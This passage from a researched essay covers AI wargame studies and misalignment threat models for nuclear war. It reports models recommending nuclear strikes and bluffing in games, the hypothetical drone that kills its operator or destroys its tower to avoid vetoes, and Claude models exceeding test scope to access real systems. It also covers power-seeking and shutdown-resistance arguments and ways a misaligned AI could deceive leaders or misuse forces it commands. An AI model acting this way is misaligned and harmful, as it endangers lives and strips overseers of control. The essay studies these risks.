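The other four models, like GPT-5.2, launched in most cases whatever the language. Japanese changed the results only for models that sometimes did not launch in English. Other languages did not always have the same effect. When Alpha was winning, French reduced Sonnet's launches to zero but raised Gemini Pro's from 53 to 100 percent.

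Touchent also tested the effect of telling Sonnet which language to reason in. In the version where Alpha was already winning, Sonnet launched 40 percent of the time when given an English prompt with no such instruction. Adding an instruction to reason in English raised the rate to 93 percent, even though it seems to ask for nothing new. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, the rate was 37 percent.

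Touchent suggests that Japanese writing connects nuclear weapons with their victims. Japanese has everyday words for the pianos, trams and trees that survived the atomic bombings. Sonnet used moral terms more often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. In English, it launched in 1 of the 13 cases where it mentioned moral considerations and in 11 of the 17 where it didn't. These results fit the explanation but don't prove it, since the model produced its reasons and its decision together. Claude also translated the prompts, which could have caused some of the difference between languages for the Claude models, but less easily for Gemini.

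### Tests later in 2026

All of these experiments used models available by early 2026. In November, a blogger published an informal test, *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), which put GPT, Grok, Mistral, Kimi and newer Claude models in charge of countries in a crisis. One scenario involved a conventional strike. An enemy was about to kill 1,000 civilians in one of the model's cities, and the only way to prevent this was to destroy a missile battery in a crowded district, which would kill 1,000 civilians there.

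Most of the models usually ordered the strike, whatever the victims' nationality. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in none of 32 runs when the victims were American, 13 when they were French, 21 when they came from a fictional country, and 27 when they were Chinese or Iranian. It struck in 10 of 12 runs when it led the United States against China, but never when only the countries' names were swapped, so that it led China against the United States.

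The effect was weaker in the smaller Haiku 5.5, and Fitoussi did not find it in the larger Opus 5.5. His samples are small, but the gap between 0 and 27 out of 32 is much too large to be due to chance. The result also agrees with the benchmark's finding that a country's name can change a model's advice, and suggests that this was still true of at least one model in November.

For *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) also ran a wargame in which AI players represented two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. They argue that nobody yet knows why models escalate and that researchers should find out. Possible causes include the rules of the game, the models' training, and the Cold War strategy books in their training data, some of which treat small nuclear weapons as usable.

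### What a game can show

A model told to play a ruthless leader may act ruthlessly just because it is playing the part well. Touchent chose the board-game format because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. A model can therefore recommend a launch in a game even if it refuses to discuss one outside it.

Payne also gave the models character profiles of the leaders they played. One profile described an "unpredictable", dramatic leader who tolerated risk, so a model that wrote about using its unpredictable reputation was partly repeating its profile. Payne responds that each model played both leaders and behaved in its own recognisable way as either. This is good evidence that the models differ from one another, but the profiles could still have made all of them more aggressive.

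The rules also rewarded force. In Payne's game, the more forceful side generally gained territory, and threats against cities didn't have their full effect until one side had used a nuclear weapon. A side could win with an all-out attack if the other side didn't launch one on the same turn. Touchent went further and deliberately made a launch the safest way to win. Models that escalate under such rules are responding correctly to the game's incentives. All of Payne's games had a winner, as his rules more or less required, but RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes simulations in which decisive victories were rare, and stalemates, pauses and bargaining were the most common outcomes.

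The benchmark doesn't award points or declare a winner, but its five options leave out much of what governments do in a crisis, such as talking to allies or sending a private message. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, models chose it 19 percent of the time. Most of the alternatives the models suggested combined the existing options or attached conditions to them, so the fixed list probably exaggerates the bluntness of the models' advice more than its aggressiveness.

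Payne's tournament is also small, with only 21 games. GPT-5.2's change under deadlines was observed in 14 appearances, two of them in the same game. The difference is probably too large to be luck, but the tournament provides little evidence of how often these models would choose nuclear weapons in other crises.

A harder problem is that nobody has run the same nuclear scenarios with human players. Payne calls the models' rate of nuclear use "remarkably high" by historical standards, but the historical record is of leaders who would have had to live with the consequences. People playing a board game might also use nuclear weapons on the last turn. Without results from human players, it's impossible to know whether the models are more aggressive than they are or about the same. A commentary in War on the Rocks makes the related point that these games produce data on language models, not on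 the human behaviour behind real wars.

Defenders of the research accept much of this. In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) writes, "No one's handing nuclear codes to ChatGPT", but models have begun to support human strategists, and he expects armies to use them soon for lower-level combat decisions. Scale AI's announcement of the benchmark, *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), likewise says, "We do not think AI should make nuclear decisions". The American military has already used Claude with targeting software in the war with Iran, so officers might plausibly ask a model about escalation.

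Their better argument is that the models' sensitivity to the set-up is itself a finding. Real crises involve deadlines, demands to win and dramatic descriptions of the enemy, the same features that critics can fairly say pushed the models towards nuclear weapons. The officer who writes the prompt may also be frightened and in a hurry. If an instruction to reason in English can more than double a model's launch rate, users can't easily tell whether its advice is a response to the crisis or to their wording.

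So the experiments are good evidence that one answer from these models does not reliably predict what they would recommend if asked again, though they give poor estimates of how often an AI adviser would recommend nuclear war. A military system with its own instructions, documents and safeguards might do better or worse, and would need its own tests.

### Why escalation is not evidence of a hidden goal

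In these experiments, the researchers gave the models an aim, which was to win, hold territory or protect a country, and the models usually explained how a nuclear strike would serve it. Choosing a strike in such a game doesn't show that a model has a hidden goal, meaning an aim of its own that it pursues against its users' wishes and conceals from them. Stories about the experiments can still give the impression that the models want a war.

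Claude's bluffs in Payne's tournament are a less obvious case because they were deceptive. But the rules required a public signal and a private action. Claude deceived only the opposing player, as a poker player does, and described its strategy to Payne in writing. Those descriptions may not reveal the real causes of its choices, but they aren't evidence of a concealed aim either.

The instability of the answers is also weak evidence against a hidden goal. If Sonnet had a firm aim of its own that favoured nuclear war, that aim would be unlikely to disappear when the model reasoned in Japanese. But a model could have an aim that appears only in some circumstances, or one that these games do not test.

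A tendency to escalate may still be misalignment in a broader sense if the developers did not intend it, and so may Sonnet's different treatment of American and Chinese civilians. Neither requires the model to have a plan. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI could contribute to a nuclear war by overwhelming leaders with information, amplifying their blind spots and speeding up escalation. An AI adviser that recommends a nuclear threat on one run and restraint on the next could do harm in this way even if its only aim is to answer the question.

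Evidence of a hidden goal would be, for example, a model repeatedly steering its own users towards a strike they had ruled out, and giving them false reasons for it, in many settings where nobody had told it to play a role. One of Fitoussi's headline claims, that Grok "would rather drag us into war than be switched off", comes a little closer. If careful tests confirmed this, it would suggest that the model had an aim nobody had given it, but an informal role-play can't establish that.

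## The scenario of a misaligned AI and nuclear war

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulation in which a drone attacked its operator, according to IoT World Today's *AI Drone May 'Kill' Its Human Operator to Accomplish Mission*. In the simulation, the drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites. It earned points for each site it destroyed, but a human gave the final "go" or "no-go". The drone attacked the operator because the operator's refusals kept it from earning points. In PolitiFact's account, after engineers trained the drone not to do that, it destroyed the communication tower the operator was using.

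No such test took place. On 2 June the conference's host, the Royal Aeronautical Society, announced that Hamilton had misspoken and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. TWZ added this correction to its report. Gizmodo quoted a statement in which Hamilton said, "We've never run that experiment, nor would we need to", as he thought the outcome was plausible without a test. The story is a good illustration of a badly specified objective, but it is not evidence of how real drones behave.

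### Why the points matter

Suppose the drone gets ten points per site and finds ten sites, and the operator forbids attacks on three of them.

| What the drone does | Points for sites | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Kills the operator, with no rule against it | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Kills the operator, with a 50-point penalty | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Destroys the tower | 100 | 0 | 100 |

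The designers wanted the drone to destroy only the sites the operator approved, but they gave it points for destroying any site. The penalty for killing the operator makes destroying the tower the drone's next best way to avoid a veto. The designers could instead award ten points for obeying a veto, so that the drone gains nothing by silencing the operator. But it might then seek out targets the operator is sure to refuse, since obeying a veto is easier than attacking.

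The story also depends on how the weapon works. Killing the operator wouldn't help a drone that needs approval before it can fire. It would help only if the drone can fire unless someone vetoes the strike, as a Patriot battery could in automatic mode. The drone's software would also have to link the vetoes to their source. A drone trained by trial and error would learn this link only if its simulator included an operator or a tower it could shoot at, and its engineers would then probably notice the problem before it flew. A more capable system might infer the link by planning, without having tried such an attack.

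### Power as a means to other goals

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, is the best-known careful version of the worry about such systems. The paper is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as military strategy or persuasion, and that make plans and understand what they could do with power over people. Money, computers and influence help with almost any goal, and a system can't pursue its goal once it is switched off. Such a system could therefore have reasons to gain power and resist correction even without hostility or a survival instinct.

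Carlsmith worries about AI systems that would actively work against the people trying to correct them. He compares this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't try to stop the people cleaning it up.

He divided the argument into six steps and estimated the probability of each by 2070, assuming that the earlier steps had happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
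| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

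Multiplied together, these give about 5 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. Someone who now treats the first two steps as certain but keeps his other figures also gets about 10 percent. He called the original estimate subjective and "highly-unstable", and small changes to the figures for several steps can change it a lot.

He also criticises a popular argument for his own conclusion. According to this argument, humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, so a more intelligent AI might control the fate of humans. He objects that chimpanzees never controlled the fate of mice, despite being more intelligent than them, and that chimpanzees did not design humans, whereas people can shape the AI systems they build.

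Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are far more pessimistic. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that developers train an AI until its behaviour looks right, rather than choosing its goals. An AI much smarter than humans would therefore probably end up with goals that only roughly resemble what its developers wanted. It would have uses for the resources people depend on, and nobody would get a second attempt at building it. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Carlsmith largely about whether people would have the chance to notice and correct failures along the way. Neither argument depends on nuclear weapons, and in the book's illustrative story the AI uses an engineered disease.

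*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified objectives, as in Hamilton's story, but no public example of a system seeking power against its makers' wishes. It described the overall evidence as concerning but inconclusive.

### Four routes to nuclear use

A misaligned AI could contribute to the use of nuclear weapons in several ways, which depend on very different assumptions.

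| Route | What has to happen | Must the AI have a hidden goal? | Is an autonomous weapon necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adviser tends to escalate | A leader follows its advice in a crisis, and nobody talks the leader out of it | No | No |
| An automated system has the wrong objective | A state lets it attack or retaliate by itself, and nobody stops it in time | No | Yes |
| An AI deceives leaders or corrupts warnings | It gains access to what leaders see, and its deception survives other checks | Yes | No |
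| An AI misuses forces it commands | A state puts it in charge, and people can't take back control in time | Yes | Yes |

The scenario in which a misaligned AI advises a leader requires the fewest assumptions. Language models have recommended nuclear threats and strikes in wargames, and staff officers already use such models for other work. But a president also hears from generals and diplomats, so the model's advice would have to influence several people or reach a leader who ignored the others.

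A fully automated successor to the Soviet Perimeter nuclear launch system could have the wrong objective. Its designers would want it to retaliate only for a nuclear attack, but they could only instruct it to respond to sensor readings, which some other disaster might also produce. Conventional weapons could also lead to nuclear war. Drones rewarded for destroying radars might attack one that warns of nuclear missiles, and the other side could take this for the start of a nuclear strike. ScienceBlog reported that Andrew Lohn, who co-wrote a 2018 paper on AI and nuclear war for the research organisation RAND, warned of pressure to use AI before it is "technologically mature" and of enemies subverting it.

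Deception is a much harder route. An AI trying to convince leaders that they were under attack would have to deceive people who can compare several sources. To make an alarm like the one in 1983 convincing, it would need to corrupt both satellite and radar warnings, or persuade the staff to ignore one of them. It would also need a goal that a nuclear war, or the fear of one, would serve. A warning program without any such goal could still mislead leaders if its objective were badly specified, for example if its makers penalised it heavily for missing attacks and only lightly for false alarms.

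An AI that already commanded armed forces could use them without breaking into any system. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, expect armed forces to give AI more and more command-and-control functions because they are competing with each other. No nuclear-armed state is known to have given an AI authority to launch nuclear weapons. But an AI that commanded only conventional drones could still attack another country's nuclear forces.

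Two of these routes don't involve an autonomous weapon. A treaty from the Geneva talks would probably not cover automated nuclear retaliation either, though it could cover the drones that attack a radar or a missile base.

### Catastrophe and extinction

A nuclear war started in any of these ways could kill billions of people without killing everyone. In 2025 RAND published a study limited to human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led it, describes the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team started from the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to find one. They examined whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

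They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to kill everyone. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions would not reach everyone, because people live in too many places. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. Some people would survive and might rebuild.

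The team worried more about disease and greenhouse gases. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, but an AI might combine several pathogens and then kill the communities that had isolated themselves. It might also arrange for a few hundred megatons of extremely powerful greenhouse gases to be made, which could make the planet uninhabitable. Vermeer thinks either would be immensely difficult and could not happen by accident.

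According to the study, an AI would need four things to cause extinction: the goal of causing it, control of the physical systems used to kill people, the ability to persuade people to help and hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating without people. A nuclear catastrophe requires far fewer of these. An AI adviser that tends to recommend escalation might contribute to one without having any of the four, because people would supply the weapons and make the decision. An automated retaliation system would need only control of the missiles.

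The last requirement also makes deliberate nuclear war an odd choice for an AI that seeks power. Such an AI would depend on power stations, chip factories and the people who run them, and a nuclear war would destroy many of these. It might gain more from the threat of war than from war itself, unless it could already manage without people or had a narrow goal that a war would achieve. The two routes without a hidden goal are therefore more worrying than they first appear, because neither requires the AI to benefit from the war.

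RAND's conclusion about nuclear weapons does not refute Carlsmith, because his argument ends with people permanently losing control, which could happen without their dying. It also does not show that most people would survive a nuclear war. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, estimates that a large one would most likely kill between one and seven billion people in the first year (Aguirre, 2020, *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*). In a November 2025 article, other RAND researchers discussed six ways AI could cause a major war and thought that it probably wouldn't cause one.

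### How misaligned are current models?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the danger that its models could cause a catastrophe through misalignment. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, notes that the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic's case depends more on its models not being severely misaligned than on its ability to contain one that is. The company thinks it "very unlikely" that a model is severely misaligned across most situations without anyone knowing. If one were, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. It also concedes that models' abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as they grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that recognises a test might behave better during it. METR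 (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had raised this problem in March about the tests of an earlier Claude model.

METR's review of the August report appeared in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

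The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight, and they used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Their reasoning matters more here than the "low" rating, because if the risk is low due to the model's limited ability, the assessment becomes less reassuring with each more capable model.

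Some failures have already affected people outside AI companies. In August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on a cybersecurity test in which it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's safeguards for generally released models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

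In four other incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests built by one of Anthropic's partners. Because of a fault in the partner's set-up, the models were told they were in a simulation without internet access when they were in fact online. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. Software flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found nothing else as severe. This suggests that such incidents are rare, although the search relied on a model to check other models' work, and an earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four.

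In these incidents, as in Hamilton's story, a system with a task to complete did things its users had not authorised. In the four cases where the models had been told that everything was simulated, that false information may explain much of what they did. The incidents are not evidence that a model seeks power, and breaking into an organisation's computers falls far short of feeding false tracks to both satellites and radars. But they do show that a model may not keep to limits that its users think are obvious, and an army giving a model a military task would also have to rely on such limits.

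The evidence is therefore weak for the two routes that require a hidden goal, and stronger for the other two. Most of the evidence also comes from one company. Outsiders know less about how misaligned other developers' models are, and very little about models that armed forces have adapted for secret work.

### Those who keep the debates apart

The Red Cross's proposals on autonomous weapons don't depend on any theory of misalignment. They apply to a mine as well as to a drone with a neural network, and someone could support all of them while thinking that superhuman AI is impossible. The harms also differ, because an AI that obeys its users isn't misaligned but can still help a dictator kill. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists several independent catastrophic risks, including the misuse of aligned AI, and argues that solving alignment removes only one of them.

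Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) complain in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that autonomous weapons have received less attention than superintelligent AI, even though worrying about the weapons requires fewer assumptions about future technology. They fear that replacing soldiers with machines will make it politically easier to start wars.

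Others consider the larger fear a distraction. *Today's AI Threat*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues against comparing AI to a nuclear war that either happens or doesn't. It instead compares AI to a nuclear winter, in which damage spreads through many connected systems, and points to disinformation and political polarisation that AI is already causing.

*Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* reports that some people called the film *Slaughterbots* a distraction from AI that improves itself without limit. The paper finds that drone swarms are unlikely to become an existential risk on their own, but that they could become a global catastrophic risk under certain conditions, including drones that cost less than a dollar each and defences that fall behind.

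Attention is limited, so either accusation could be true of a particular newspaper or foundation, but neither shows that either danger is unreal. A government can require a person to approve strikes and also test its language models for deception, and the two jobs mostly need different experts.

### Those who connect them

Aguirre makes the most detailed case for a connection, calling rules on autonomous weapons a "dry-run" for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most mental work as well as people. In both cases, countries may neglect safety because they fear coming second. He argues that rival armed forces will not suddenly start cooperating when AGI arrives, and that most bodies now working on AI rules omit military questions. Agreeing on rules for weapons that few people want would give governments practice at cooperating.

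He also sees technical parallels. An army wants to predict what its weapons will do, but an enemy that can predict them too can exploit them, so there is pressure to make weapons that improvise. Two such systems fighting each other might react unpredictably and too fast for people to intervene. Unlike the errors of a poor image classifier, this problem gets worse as the AI gets better.

A weapon that can refuse an illegal order might also refuse a legal one, including an order to stop, which is close to what misalignment researchers worry about. But making weapons unable to refuse orders removes one of the barriers to atrocities, and this is the fear behind *Slaughterbots*.

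Hendrycks and colleagues likewise discuss autonomous weapons and military command systems in their chapter on the AI race. They argue that a country that doesn't risk its own soldiers will face less scrutiny at home when it attacks, and that an arms race could lead to conflicts large enough to threaten humanity's survival. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly connects autonomous weapons to automated retaliation and nuclear arsenals. But it overstates the evidence when it says that AI systems "consistently recommend more aggressive actions than human strategists". The study it cites on escalation, by Rivera and colleagues, had no human players to compare with the models.

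Fear of misaligned AI could itself increase the danger of nuclear war. In a 2023 essay in *Time*, Yudkowsky called for an international halt to large AI training runs, backed by air strikes on data centres that violated it. He wrote that countries should be willing to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to enforce the halt. That makes sense if almost any superhuman AI would kill everyone, as he believes. For someone who accepts Carlsmith's figures, the risk of nuclear war from the air strikes might be as serious as the risk from AI.

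### Would weapons rules make misaligned AI less dangerous?

Kyle Bogosian argued that people worried about AI risk should not spend effort on the campaign for a ban (Bogosian, *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*). A commenter on Aguirre's essay raised similar doubts. He suggested that the landmine treaty may have taught governments little that would help with AGI, and that agreements on civilian AI or supercomputers might be easier to reach. He also argued that a ban would give engineers fewer chances to learn how to build weapons that behave safely. He wanted AGI to be developed responsibly rather than banned.

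Aguirre replied that the treaty against biological weapons is a better comparison, and that engineers could still practise on defensive and non-lethal systems. He thought easier agreements would prove less, because the purpose is to show that states can agree on something their armed forces care about.

They also disagreed about the number of lives at stake. Aguirre cites estimates of between 0.5 and 20 percent for the chance of a nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades. If such a war killed one to seven billion people, the expected toll would be between 5 million and 1.4 billion deaths. If autonomous weapons made the war a tenth more likely, they would add between 500,000 and 140 million expected deaths. The commenter estimated that the weapons might save 650,000 lives over 30 years by preventing a quarter of the 87,000 annual deaths in wars involving states. To cancel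 that benefit, the weapons would have to make nuclear war 13 percent more likely at Aguirre's lowest figures, or about 0.05 percent more likely at his highest.

Nobody has measured how autonomous weapons affect the chance of nuclear war, and they could even reduce it. The commenter thought that incidents would be less likely to escalate if fewer people died in them. The calculation shows that a small increase in the chance of nuclear war could outweigh the soldiers' lives saved, but it doesn't show that autonomous weapons would cause such an increase.

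The Geneva talks have so far given little support to Aguirre's hope that weapons rules would be the easiest agreement to reach. Six years after his essay, states still have not decided whether any rules will be binding. The talks may still be useful practice, if only because they have shown how easily one or two powers can block a consensus. Governments that wanted an agreement on AGI might then choose another forum from the start.

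Some proposed weapons rules would reduce the danger more directly. The December 2025 Geneva draft recommended that a weapon be unable to change its mission significantly without a person, and that people be able to deactivate it. Both would address the failure in Hamilton's story, provided the off switch didn't depend on a tower the drone could destroy. Limiting how many armed drones software can command would also leave a misaligned AI with fewer weapons to misuse. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect a superhuman AI to find another way to do harm, but a less capable one might not.

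These rules would not address an AI adviser that recommends a nuclear threat or a program that distorts a warning. Reducing those risks would require testing the software and staffing the warning centre and the leader's office with people who have independent information and the time to use it.
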